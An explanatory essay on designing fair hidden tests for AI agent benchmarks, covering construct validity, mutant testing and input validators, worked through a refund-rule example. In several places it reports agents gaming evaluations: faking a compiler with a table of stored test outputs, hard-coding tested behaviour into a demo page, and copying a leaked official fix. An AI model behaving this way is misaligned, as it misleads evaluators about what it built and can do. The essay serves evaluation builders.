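# Fair and unfair hidden tests in AI benchmark design

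## What may a hidden test fairly hide?

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the results. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, until it judges the task finished. The agent gets a description of the task, perhaps with an example or two, and the benchmark usually scores the finished work with hidden tests, which use cases the agent has never seen. A hidden test is fair when it applies a requirement stated in the description to a new input, and unfair when it fails the agent for missing a requirement that the description never gave.

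### From task to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark that follows the usual sequence. The agent receives the code of a popular Python project and a bug report, then edits the code. The benchmark then runs the project's test suite on the edited code. The agent passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing that used to work has broken.

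Other agent benchmarks have the same parts. The *public task* is everything the agent may read before the benchmark scores it: the instruction, the example cases and the project files. The *hidden tests* are the cases that decide the score, which the agent does not see while working. Builders also keep a *reference solution*, their own correct answer, which they run through the hidden tests to show that passing is possible.

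A pass is supposed to support a conclusion about the agent's skill. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for that inference. The task must be solvable exactly when the agent has the skill in question (task validity), and the tests must give a pass exactly when the agent has solved the task (outcome validity). All-or-nothing scoring makes outcome validity harder to achieve, because one bad test among fifty is enough to fail a correct solution.

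### Why the tests stay out of sight

An agent that can see the tests that decide its score can write code that passes them and does nothing else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification, a suite of visible tests and a second suite that the agent never saw. In one extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it delivered recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent dropped it because the table scored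 higher on the visible tests.

Such blatant fraud was rare in their runs. Far more often, the agents built features that worked one at a time, as the visible tests checked them, but broke when a hidden test combined them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Agents can tailor their work to a test suite without seeing its code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a table component from one web framework as a reusable library for another, and scored the work with 222 tests. In six runs the agents had no access to the suite and passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve they could run the suite and see which tests passed, but only by name, and eleven of those runs ended with 221 or 222 tests passing. Yet in seven of the twelve, parts of the requested library were missing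 or unused, and the agent had written the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page on which the tests ran. One of the two agents did this much more than the other, and eighteen runs are a small sample.

Even so, agents do not always cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. With a single expected value changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of those drawn from short programming problems, where it also worked without tools. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) also found little cheating on short problems. Its prompt told agents that only the visible tests mattered, yet a check by a language model, with human inspection of whatever it flagged, found only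 two hard-coded answers across all problems, languages and models.

Hiding the tests reduced the cheating that Zhong and colleagues measured to near zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, unaltered tasks. Part of that drop probably comes from losing a debugging aid. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), two models scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when the repository contained tests for behaviour that had to keep working, even though the tests for the new behaviour stayed hidden. But visible tests can also reveal requirements that the instruction leaves out. To the extent that they did so here, agents that could not see them had to guess, and the resulting drop in scores is weak evidence about their skill.

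Hidden tests must also be inaccessible to the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs, in which the official fix and its hidden tests were in a folder the agent could read. The agent extracted and ran the tests, compared its changed files with the official versions until they matched byte for byte, and submitted the official fix as its own. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues advise builders to isolate agents fully from the correct answers.

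### Instances and requirements

Builders therefore have good reasons to hide something, but it is hard to say what. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, gives the clearest rule, which was needed to decide which tasks in a benchmark called CooperBench were sound. The rule is that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." A benchmark may withhold the test code, the particular inputs, the edge cases and the reference solution, but the standard by which it accepts or rejects an answer must have support in what the agent could read.

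Their examples concern file formats and error messages. If a public specification requires correct handling of all valid JSON, a common text format for data, a hidden test may fairly use any valid JSON file the agent has never seen, however awkward. If the specification asks for support of JSON and CSV, a format for tables, it is unfair for the hidden tests to also require YAML, a third format, because careful work on JSON and CSV would not prepare the agent for it. It is also unfair to ask for a program that writes an error log and then accept only one exact sentence that the task never published. Du and colleagues found real examples of both faults in CooperBench.

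The YAML test is unfair because it requires something the task didn't ask for. The log test checks work the task did ask for but accepts only one way of doing it. A builder who looks only for extra features will miss the log test's fault, because the test appears to check something the task mentions.

Other builders have reached much the same rule. Anthropic writes that "everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description". In its example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work at the command line, a task asks for a script without naming the file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, so a sound script saved elsewhere fails. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write the server side of applications, applies the rule during construction. A reviewing agent compares candidate hidden tests with the visible specification and rejects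 any that need behaviour the specification does not uniquely support. Requiring unique support rules out the log test as well as the YAML test.

A hidden test can be very hard and still follow the rule. Many of the hidden tests in *SpecBench* combine features that the visible tests check separately, such as a database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and then filters the groups. Zhao and colleagues consider that these tests add no requirements, because the specification requires each feature and includes a statement that the system will face such combinations. Without that statement, the case for calling the tests fair would be weaker but still reasonable, because few people would call a database finished if its features worked only one at a time.

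### A refund task

For example, a public task might ask for a program that handles refunds. A refund of amount a is automatic if a ≤ L and needs approval otherwise. The program reads the limit L from a configuration file. The task's one public example has L = 100 and a = 40, so the refund is automatic.

The comparison of a with L is the task's *rule*, a requirement on behaviour that stays the same in every test case. The amount and the limit are *declared parameters*, quantities described in the public task as changeable from case to case. A *legal value* is any value of a declared parameter that fits the range or description in the public task. A hidden test is fair if it applies a stated rule to legal values, and unfair if it enforces an *unstated rule*, one that the agent can neither read nor discover in the public task.

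Here are four cases that a builder might put in the hidden suite.

| Hidden case | Input | Result the test expects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new amount | L = 100, a = 70 | automatic | fair |
| A new limit | L = 250, a = 180 | automatic | fair |
| An amount equal to the limit | L = 100, a = 100 | automatic | fair |
| A young account | L = 100, a = 40, account 12 days old | refused, because the account is under 30 days old | unfair |

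Nobody is likely to object to the new amount. The new limit is fair too, even though the only limit the agent saw was 100, because the instruction requires the program to read L from a configuration file. An agent that reads that requirement knows that the limit can change, even without an example in which it does.

A hidden test can fairly check an amount equal to the limit because the task says "≤". Testing the exact boundary is ordinary practice. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a method for building agents from behavioural specifications, lists an order value exactly at the refund threshold among its hidden tests. If the instruction had said only that a limit separates automatic refunds from the rest, either result would be defensible, and a test that accepted only one would be unfair. Careful people make mistakes of this kind. Anthropic reports that METR,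 an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score while the grading required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

The young-account case is unfair by every criterion. The public task does not mention account age or refusal, and the only results it describes are automatic payment and a request for approval. A programmer who has worked in retail might suspect that some rule about new customers exists, but she could not infer the 30-day threshold by reading the task more carefully.

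But if the project files include a policy document with the 30-day rule, and the instruction tells the agent to follow the company's policies, the same input and expected result make a fair test. The term *requirement* therefore has to cover more than what the instruction states. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts both what the task text states and what follows from that text together with the project's documented behaviour. Because fairness depends on how the hidden test relates to the public task, a reviewer needs to read both.

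### What the score ends up measuring

Educational testing already has terms for these faults. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two major threats to the meaning of a score. Both concern the *construct*, the skill or knowledge that a test is meant to measure.

*Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the skill. A refund suite that keeps L at 100 throughout has this fault because it never checks whether the program reads the configuration file. The 222 tests in the experiment by Ma and colleagues also have it, if taken as a measure of the whole assignment. The task asked for a reusable library, but the tests checked only the behaviour of a page that was supposed to use it, so the researchers added a separate audit of the library. Such omissions can also make rankings wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite work on SWE-bench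 Verified in which unit tests missed important edge cases, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the skill being tested raises or lowers the score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is an exam in a school subject whose questions are so hard to read that poor readers score below their knowledge of the subject. Unfair hidden tests also add irrelevant difficulty. In the 30-day case, a program that follows the stated rule perfectly gets a low score, and agents pass only by a lucky guess. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a sight-reading test uses a piece that some of the musicians already know. Leaked tests have the same effect, as do tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench,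 a customer service benchmark, because some of the requests were deliberately impossible and an empty response counted as a correct refusal.

The notation in *TestJack* helps distinguish the two threats. B(P) is the behaviour that the public task requires, and B(T) is the behaviour that the tests check. An agent can get anything in B(P) but outside B(T) wrong and still pass, because it is untested. If B(T) includes behaviour outside B(P), the tests enforce an unstated rule, and an agent can fail despite doing everything the task requires. The two sets would be equal in a perfect suite, but no finite suite achieves this for a task of any size. Benchmarks therefore normally underrepresent the required behaviour to some degree, but they can in principle avoid enforcing unstated rules.

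A builder who works against one threat can worsen the other. Each hidden case added to widen coverage may enforce a requirement missing from the task, while deleting every disputed case may leave a suite that checks very little. Messick thought both threats were present in all assessments. He also called deciding what is irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue", since the answer depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics to others may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. The refund task is meant to measure whether a program follows the rule it is given, so the age of the account should not affect the score. A builder who wanted to measure knowledge of how shops usually treat new customers could argue for including account age, but would have to state that aim when reporting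 the result.

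## When does a new value show whether the agent followed the rule?

In the refund task, passing the fair case with a new amount (L = 100, a = 70) is very weak evidence that the agent followed the rule. A program that pays every refund automatically, without checking the limit, also passes. A hidden case *exercises* a rule when a program without the rule fails the case and a correct program passes. If a correct program also fails, the failure has some other cause.

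### Three wrong refund programs

Suppose three agents submit faulty programs. W1 pays every refund automatically. W2 compares the refund amount a with 100, the limit in the public example, instead of reading the limit L from the configuration file. W3 reads the limit but tests a < L where the task requires a ≤ L, so it sends a refund equal to the limit for approval. All three handle the public example (L = 100, a = 40) correctly, so an agent that tests its program only on that example won't find the fault.

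| Case (L, a) | Result the test expects | Correct program | W1: always pays | W2: limit fixed at 100 | W3: "less than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 70) | automatic | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| (100, 150) | approval | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| (250, 180) | automatic | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| (50, 60) | approval | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| (100, 100) | automatic | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
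| (100, 40), account 12 days old | refused | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |

W1 goes wrong only when a > L and W3 only when a = L, so a suite needs at least two cases to catch both. W2 goes wrong only when the amount falls between the real limit and 100 (L < a ≤ 100 or 100 < a ≤ L), so a new limit is not enough to expose it. With L = 250 and a = 40, for example, W2 correctly pays automatically, even though it never opened the configuration file. A builder who sees a new limit in the list of cases could easily believe that the suite checks whether programs read the file.

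Together, (50, 60) and (100, 100) catch all three programs. But W1 and W2 both fail (50, 60), so the builder can't tell from that failure which mistake the agent made. Replacing (50, 60) with (100, 150) and (250, 180) adds one case and lets the builder tell the two mistakes apart.

Whether a case is useful also depends on which wrong programs the builder is considering. The case (100, 70) catches none of these three programs, but it would catch one that sends every refund for approval.

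All four programs fail the young-account case, whether or not they read the limit and compare it correctly, so the case gives no information about the refund rule. It can even reverse the ranking, since a program that refuses every refund passes it and the correct program fails. Under all-or-nothing scoring, this one case also gives all four programs the same score, even though the other five cases showed differences between them.

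### An agent that passes by doing nothing

A program that always gives the same answer passes whenever the test expects that answer. This is how an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues explain that the benchmark counted an impossible request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, as a success if the agent left the airline's records unchanged, as an agent that does nothing always will. Without applying any of the airline's rules, the empty-response agent outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which had solved 35% of the tasks. The same fault affected 6% of tasks in the retail half of the benchmark.

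The figures are for the version of τ-bench that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025. They don't apply to later versions, which may no longer have the fault.

Impossible requests belong in such a benchmark, because a good service agent has to refuse some customers. But a refusal and a failure to act left the same records. A builder could pair each impossible request with a similar possible one and give credit only for handling both correctly, so that an agent that does nothing would fail every pair.

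Another remedy is to require the agent to refuse explicitly. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, the method for building agents from behavioural specifications, requires the agent to end each turn with one structured response containing its decision and its evidence. The tests check the decision directly, so an empty reply can't pass as a refusal.

### Mutants and the empty-axis check

W1, W2 and W3 are *mutants*, copies of the reference solution, each with one required behaviour deliberately removed or broken. Running every mutant on every case produces a table like the one above. A mutant that passes every case points to a behaviour that the suite doesn't check.

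*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to decide which tasks to include. In each of its 72 tasks, an agent adds a game mechanic to a project in Godot, a game engine. The reference solution must pass every case by a clear margin, and each mutant must fail at least one scenario. The builders also write a "naive" solution that must fail. It contains mistakes that an experienced engineer might make without understanding the mechanic, such as planning a route once and never updating it.

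Builders create the formal mutants after they have written the task and its tests, so Che and colleagues require an earlier test for their larger tasks, the *empty-axis check*. An axis is a difficulty that the designer claims the task contains. For each axis, the designer writes an implementation with one defect and runs it on every scenario. The implementation must fail because of that defect, without causing failures on the other axes. For example, a designer may claim that a task tests whether a mechanic keeps correct time when the simulation step changes length. If a program that merely counts steps passes, the axis is empty, and the designer has to change the scenarios or drop the claim.

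A quicker way to test a suspect axis is to run the same situation under two configurations that differ only in the relevant constant and compare the results. In the refund task, a designer could hold the amount a at 40 and run the reference solution with L = 100 and then L = 250. Both runs pay automatically, so no case with these values can show whether a program read the limit. At a = 180, the results differ, and W2 gets one of them wrong.

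An escaped mutant doesn't always call for another test. Che and colleagues want the builder to review each one and add a check if it reveals a real gap. If the specification allows the mutant's behaviour, such as a different way of breaking ties, the builder only records the reason. W3 would be allowed if the refund task hadn't specified the result at the exact limit.

The builders also run a *behaviour-preserving control*, a second correct implementation written differently, to detect tests that reject permitted solutions. For the refund rule, the control might check that L − a ≥ 0. If the control fails a new test, the test is too narrow.

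Mutants must also misbehave in practice. TDAD makes its mutants by rewriting an agent's prompt so that the agent, for example, skips identity checks or reveals personal data. A separate probe then checks that the behaviour has changed. About 87% of the planned faults took effect, and TDAD excluded the rest from the count. The visible tests caught between 86% and 100% of the working mutants, but this doesn't directly measure how well the hidden tests distinguish faulty agents from correct ones.

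All these checks cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. An agent can still get the refund rule wrong in a way that none of the mutants represents.

### Why many seeds may add little

Builders can produce hidden cases with little work by designing one *scenario*, the structure of a test case, and letting random *seeds* fill in the numbers. In the refund task, a scenario might fix the limit at 100 and draw the amount at random between 1 and 99. Fifty seeds would give fifty different cases, and W1, W2 and W3 would pass them all.

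Drawing the limit at random as well helps much more with W1 and W2 than with W3. Suppose both numbers are whole dollars, drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 1,000. W1 then fails about half the cases and W2 about 41%. W3 fails only when the two numbers are equal, which happens on average once in a thousand draws, so a hundred seeds have only about a one-in-ten chance of catching it. One case written by hand, with a = L, always catches it.

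Che and colleagues warn their task designers against building the scored cases from one structure with small random changes. The seeds then become near-copies of one trap and carry "about one bit of information", because a program passes all of them if it has the right mechanic and fails all of them if it doesn't. In their benchmark, people and coding agents design the structure and events of each scenario in advance, and the seeds vary the numbers only within ranges that keep it solvable. The 403 scenarios yield 1,451 test cases, or between three and four per scenario. Even these few repeats are useful, since a badly written route-finder may get through one layout by luck.

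Tests that use new random values can still pass many incorrect programs. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write programs for graphics processors, drew new numbers for the input arrays but kept the arrays' shapes and memory layout the same. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. They also give a simpler example, the function relu(x), which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A program that always returns 0 would pass any number of tests with random negative inputs.

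A single mistake can likewise cause many tests to fail. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a task with 20 listed requirements and 137 tests of the requested behaviour. The agent built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, violating requirement 18. All sixteen tests that called the functions from the specified location failed. A count of failed tests would make this one mistake look like a much larger gap in the work.

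### How much the hidden scenarios matter

In one of Che and colleagues' tasks, the agent rebuilds the code that moves a character. The character must climb any step up to a stated height, from any direction, but must not climb taller obstacles. In the public preview, the character approaches a single step from one side. In a scored scenario, the character approaches from the opposite side, and a wall above the height limit stands farther along. The rule is the same, but code that handles only the preview's direction or climbs every obstacle fails the scored scenario.

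To measure what such scenarios contribute, Che and colleagues rescored existing work with part of the evaluation removed (an *ablation*). They used 36 of the tasks, with 666 mutants and the submissions of 20 configurations. Each configuration pairs a model with a program that lets it act as an agent. The full evaluation had failed 488 of the submissions.

| Evaluation | Mutants that passed, of 666 | Failing submissions that became passes, of 488 |
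|---|---|---|
| Public preview scenario only | 508 (76.3%) | 418 (85.7%) |
| All scenarios, but only the final state of each run | 236 (35.4%) | 64 (13.1%) |

With the preview alone, the average solve rate rose by 58.1 percentage points, from about a third of the tasks to about nine-tenths. The agents could run the preview while they worked, and they launched the game at least once in 99% of sessions, so their code unsurprisingly handled it in most cases. They could also draw new numbers for the preview scenario themselves. Across all 72 tasks, the best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed the preview scenario every time but solved only 52.78% of the tasks.

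The other ablation kept every scenario but checked only the end of each run. In one task, an enemy must cross an arena to reach a goal without touching a wall. If it clips a corner on the way, it can still finish in the right place and pass a check of its final position. The full evaluation checks the state of the game at every step. A test with a well-chosen value can therefore still miss a violation if it doesn't check the steps where the violation occurs.

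The share of escaped mutants depends partly on the benchmark's design, because the builders designed scenarios to catch those specific mutants, so removing scenarios was bound to let many escape. The agents' submissions are better evidence because nobody wrote them to fit the tests. A submission counts as failing if it fails the full evaluation, which could itself contain mistakes, but those mistakes would have to be very common to explain 418 changed results.

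Che and colleagues also found that 127 of the 666 mutants passed the original checks, which were written without mutants. These mutants exposed 24 missing checks in 19 of the 36 tasks. After the repair, the reference solutions and the behaviour-preserving controls still passed.

Yet the repair changed only three agent results from pass to fail, across two tasks and three models. The comparison covered nine models, each with two agent programs, which would give 648 results if every combination attempted every task. Che and colleagues conclude that checking only correct solutions leaves gaps large enough to change outcomes. They are right, but the effect on these scores was tiny, perhaps because a submission with one of the unchecked faults usually had another fault that the original tests caught. The case for mutants may grow stronger as agents improve and more of their failed programs have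 only one fault, since the original tests would miss such a program if they didn't check for that fault.

### Building variants around a fixed rule

The value that changes between cases need not be a number. In another task that Mehta and colleagues describe, the agent had to implement default values for function parameters in a programming language. The specification required them for both anonymous functions, written `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, written `func f(a = 1)`. The agent chose an approach that handled only the anonymous form, and every test it wrote used that form. Its own tests passed, but both hidden test suites failed.

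Testing the named form was fair because the specification required it, and informative because it distinguished a program that followed the whole rule from one that followed half of it. The agent had based its own tests on its code, so they could not reveal what the code left out. After further training, the same model started with the specification's named example and then tried several other forms, including parameter lists that spanned multiple lines. Mehta and colleagues took this case from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is.

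*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* turns this approach into a procedure. Its test writer creates a visible main test for every branch of the agent's decision rules and hides variants of it. Some variants reword the customer's request, and the agent's decision must stay the same. Others come in pairs that differ only in the condition under test, and the decision must change. For the refund rule, such a pair could be refunds of 70 and 150 with the limit at 100, and a program that always gives the same answer would fail one of them. Every expected result must follow from the specification, so the variants change the situation but not the rule.

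The more rules there are, the harder it is to know which ones a case tests. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 problems in six fields, including taxation, procurement and cybersecurity, with an average of about nine connected rules per problem. A language model extracts the rules from real documents and maps how they depend on one another, and people correct the map. The model then writes a small scenario for each rule, designed so that nobody can resolve it without that rule. For a rule on tax residence, the scenario could be a spreadsheet of the days a taxpayer spent in a country.

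The model then combines the small scenarios one at a time, keeping the rules fixed but adjusting dates, names and units so that the files agree. After each step, experts check that the combined scenario is consistent and that the rules are enough to solve it. Yuan and colleagues build scenarios in steps because generating a complex scenario in one go gives little control over which rules it tests.

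They also run each problem with the necessary rules supplied, to distinguish failures to apply the rules from failures to find them. GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of the 11 models overall, scored 60.43% with the rules supplied and 55.29% when it had to find them in the original documents. Finding the rules therefore accounts for only a small part of the points it lost.

However, combining scenarios can weaken the link between a rule and the final answer. If an exemption cancels a person's whole tax bill, a mistake in calculating a deduction leaves the answer unchanged. The scenario can still be consistent and solvable, so it would pass both of the experts' checks. A builder could look for such cases by solving each finished problem again with one rule deleted at a time. If the answer stays the same, the problem doesn't test that rule.

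## What makes a parameter declared, and which values are legal?

In the refund task, the agent knows that the limit L can change, but not which values it can take. A hidden case could set L to 0, 99.50, or the word "none", and reasonable people could disagree about whether each of these is fair. A builder can prevent this by stating both that a parameter varies and which values are legal.

### Item forms

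Educational testing had an exact way to do this by the 1960s. Wells Hively developed the *item form* in 1963 to define what a mathematics test covers, and Hively, Patterson and Page (1968), in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests*, were the first to use it in research. An item form consists of a fixed question with one or more blanks, plus the set of values that can fill each blank. In *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items* (1993), Meisner, Luecht and Reckase give an example with three blanks:

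- Question: For all x, (ax + b)(c) = ?
- Values of a: whole numbers from 2 to 9
- Values of b and c: whole numbers from 1 to 9

This form defines 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 questions. They include (3x + 2)(5) but not (3x + 2)(−5). In benchmark terms, multiplying out the bracket is the rule, the blanks are declared parameters, and the sets contain their legal values.

A benchmark has to put the sets of legal values, or a description of them, in the public task. An agent usually writes its program before it sees any hidden value, so the program has to handle every value that might come up. A student doesn't need to know the sets, because each question shows its own numbers.

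As with refund amounts, a legal value doesn't always test the rule. The form above lets c equal 1, and in that case students who multiply only one of the two terms by c still get the right answer.

Legal values can also differ in difficulty. Meisner and colleagues used 16 question-generating algorithms to add questions to eight versions of the ACT, an American college entrance test, and about 426 students answered each version. For six of the algorithms, the share of correct answers differed between versions by more than chance would explain. One of the six generated questions about the sum of the two solutions of an equation such as x² + x − 12 = 0. About 46% of students answered correctly when the coefficient of x was 1, and about 56% when it was 2, 3 or 4. A builder who replaces old hidden values with new ones from the same set may therefore change the scores without changing the rule.

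### Constraints and validators

Programming contests resemble agent benchmarks more closely, because contestants also write a program before they see the inputs that will judge it. The problem statement gives constraints on those inputs, usually as ranges. For the refund task, the constraint line could be:

`1 ≤ L ≤ 1000 and 1 ≤ a ≤ 1000, where L and a are whole numbers of dollars`

A *validator* is a short program that checks each hidden input against the constraints. In Python, the check for this line could be:

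```python
def is_legal(L, a):
    return all(type(v) is int and 1 <= v <= 1000 for v in (L, a))
```

It accepts L = 1000 with a = 1000, and it rejects limits of 0, 99.50 and "none".

Constraints can also cover how the parts of an input relate to each other. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) mentions a problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, that asks for an ordering in which every item comes after the items it depends on. The problem statement guarantees that the dependencies contain no cycle. If a hidden input contains one, no correct ordering exists, and a program that crashes on that input does not violate the statement. A range check would miss the cycle, so the validator has to check for cycles directly.

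The same standard applies to an input designed to break a particular program. Such an input reveals a fault only if the statement allows it.

### Generated inputs without validators

Contest sites don't always release their hidden tests, so people who turn contest problems into datasets often generate their own. The builders of CodeContests, a 2022 dataset, randomly changed existing test inputs and determined the expected output by agreement among 30 accepted solutions. Xie and colleagues describe illegal inputs as a known fault of its tests and of those in TACO, a similar 2023 dataset.

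An input isn't legal just because correct programs agree on how to handle it. Suppose a random change turns a refund of 40 into −40. Most programs that compare a with L will pay it automatically, so "automatic" looks like the right answer. A program that stops with an error on negative amounts then fails the test, even though it handles every legal refund correctly.

Xie and colleagues compared methods of generating tests by rebuilding several of them for 41 problems published in 2026 on Codeforces, another contest site. They wanted 60 legal inputs per problem from the older methods. On the 27 problems with records, the CodeContests method at first produced a median of 14, and a method modelled on EvalPlus, a 2023 project that alters inputs according to their data types, produced a median of 39. Illegal inputs explain only part of the shortfall, because inputs were also removed when the reference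 solutions disagreed. The rebuilt CodeContests method could alter only the public samples, while the original could use private tests as well.

Later generators include validation. CodeContests+, a 2025 successor to CodeContests, has one agent role for generating inputs and another for validating them. Xie and colleagues also used validators in their audit of AtCoder, and the results show how much depends on validation.

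For the audit, five coding agents each wrote test inputs for 106 problems, given each problem's statement and one correct solution. Xie and colleagues ran these inputs on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted as correct. They flagged a submission if it crashed or its output differed from the majority answer of eight reference solutions. After further checks, they confirmed that 906 submissions were faulty on legal inputs and dropped another 1,094 that had failed only on illegal inputs. Without the validators, they would have counted those too, more than doubling the total, although some of the 1,094 may have real faults that a legal input would reveal.

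The illegal inputs that did this made up only 0.08% to 3.79% of each agent's inputs on the 103 problems, out of 106, that had a validator. One illegal input can make every program that relied on the constraint it violates fail a test, and under all-or-nothing scoring each of those programs then fails the whole task.

Validators can be wrong too. In the AtCoder audit, a language model wrote each validator from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs that the validator would check. This precaution is sensible because a builder who has just found an input that breaks many programs has a motive to interpret the constraints loosely. Each validator then had to accept every official input and reject an empty one.

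A model from a different family also generated invalid inputs intended to get past a sample of the validators. It produced 354 inputs with a damaged format and 62 well-formed inputs that broke a constraint, such as a permutation with a repeated number. The validators accepted none of them. The evidence from the 62 is modest, because validators that wrongly accepted 3% of such inputs would still have about a 15% chance of accepting none of the 62.

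Xie and colleagues worried less about validators that were too strict, since these could only make them miss faulty submissions. Strictness is a bigger problem for a benchmark builder, because a validator that checks `v < 1000` instead of `v <= 1000` discards the boundary cases, which are often the most likely to expose a mistake.

Tests that use only legal inputs can still be hard to pass. On the Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues collected 63 faulty programs that passed all the public samples, then measured how many each method caught with up to 50 legal inputs per problem. A coding agent's inputs caught 95.2%, compared with 80.9% for the CodeContests+ method, 71.1% for the EvalPlus-style method and 50.5% for the CodeContests method. The agent also had the fewest legal inputs, about 44 per problem. The percentages are useful only for comparing the methods, because the 63 include only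 programs that at least one method caught.

### Tasks without numeric ranges

Many agent tasks take documents or records as input, and a builder can't describe those with a few inequalities. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for such tasks. The benchmark contains 300 programming tasks in ten languages other than English, each involving a local convention such as a calendar or a sorting order. The tests run the agent's program on the supplied files and then on new ones.

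Kim and colleagues require the instruction to make clear that the supplied files are examples, not the complete input. Otherwise an agent could reasonably write a program for those files alone, and a new file would test behaviour that the agent could not have inferred. The instruction must also unambiguously state anything unrelated to the local convention, such as the output format.

One task asks for a script that splits Czech sentences into lines of a given width. Czech typography doesn't allow a line break after a one-letter preposition such as "k" or "s", between a number and its unit, or between a title and the name. The instruction lists several of these patterns and says that there are others, that all of them apply, and that the script will also run on a different file. The hidden sentences use patterns that the samples don't contain. Kim and colleagues consider this fair because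 the Czech rules form a finite, closed set, which a general solution can cover in full.

Each spacing pattern is, strictly speaking, a small rule of its own rather than a new value. But unlike the 30-day account rule in the refund task, the hidden patterns belong to a set that the instruction points to as a whole, so the agent knows what to look up. It may still be unclear exactly which patterns are in the set. The instruction refers to "the canonical rules a competent Czech typographer would apply", which doesn't settle which style guide the tests follow if two guides disagree about a pattern. The instruction could settle this by naming one guide.

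When the cases are unbounded, Kim and colleagues require the instruction and tests to define a finite range, and they exclude the challenge if that isn't possible. Their example is a task that assigns German products to the reduced VAT rate of 7% or the standard rate of 19%. The law contains so many exceptions that, in their view, no general solution captures them. The instruction therefore specifies the law as of 1 January 2026 and a list of products, and the tests stay within that range. The task is still hard because many German product names are compounds in which the main noun sets the rate and the word before it is misleading.

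"Unbounded" here refers to the number of separate facts the agent would need, not the number of possible inputs. The refund rule covers a million different amounts with one comparison. But the agent can't infer the tax exception for one kind of food from the exception for another, so even after handling a hundred products correctly, it may have no basis for taxing the next one.

### Malformed input when the task doesn't mention errors

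Suppose the configuration file gives L as "none" and the refund task doesn't mention errors. A program could stop with an error message, send every refund for approval or use a default limit. The task doesn't favour any of these, so a test that requires one enforces an unstated rule. A test that accepts all of them is fair but checks almost nothing. The builder should leave the case out, as a contest validator would.

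A builder who cares about error handling can make it testable with one sentence, such as "If L is missing or is not a number, exit with code 2." A missing limit then becomes a legal input with a stated result. Existing code can serve the same purpose if it already handles other bad settings consistently and the instruction asks the agent to follow the project's conventions.

A test that rejects automatic refunds when the limit is unreadable might be justified on the grounds that any competent programmer would avoid paying them. This argument relies on an implied requirement, which has to be justified separately. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify a test that checks for a particular error message.

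Unusual input isn't necessarily malformed. An empty list, for example, could be valid input for a program that processes refunds. Contest statements usually settle this with a minimum length. If an agent task doesn't give one, the builder should add it before testing the empty list.

### Legal but extreme values

If the task states that L and a run from 1 to 1000, a hidden test that sets both to 1000 is fair, even if no shop would set such a limit, because the agent could read the range and test the endpoints itself. In the AtCoder audit, the agents' strategies included using maximum sizes, boundary values and numbers large enough to overflow.

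Extreme values can reveal mistakes that ordinary ones miss. Suppose the stated range for L starts at 0, and an agent writes `limit = config_limit or 100` in Python, intending 100 as the default for a missing value. Python treats 0 as false, so when a test sets the limit to 0, the program replaces it with 100 and pays a refund of 40 without the required approval. The test is fair because the stated range includes 0. If no range were stated, the agent could argue that many programs use 0 to mean "no limit".

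A verbal description of a parameter can allow absurd values. "An amount in dollars" could be 10³⁰ dollars, which is more money than exists. A builder who wants to test numbers of that size should first state a range that includes them.

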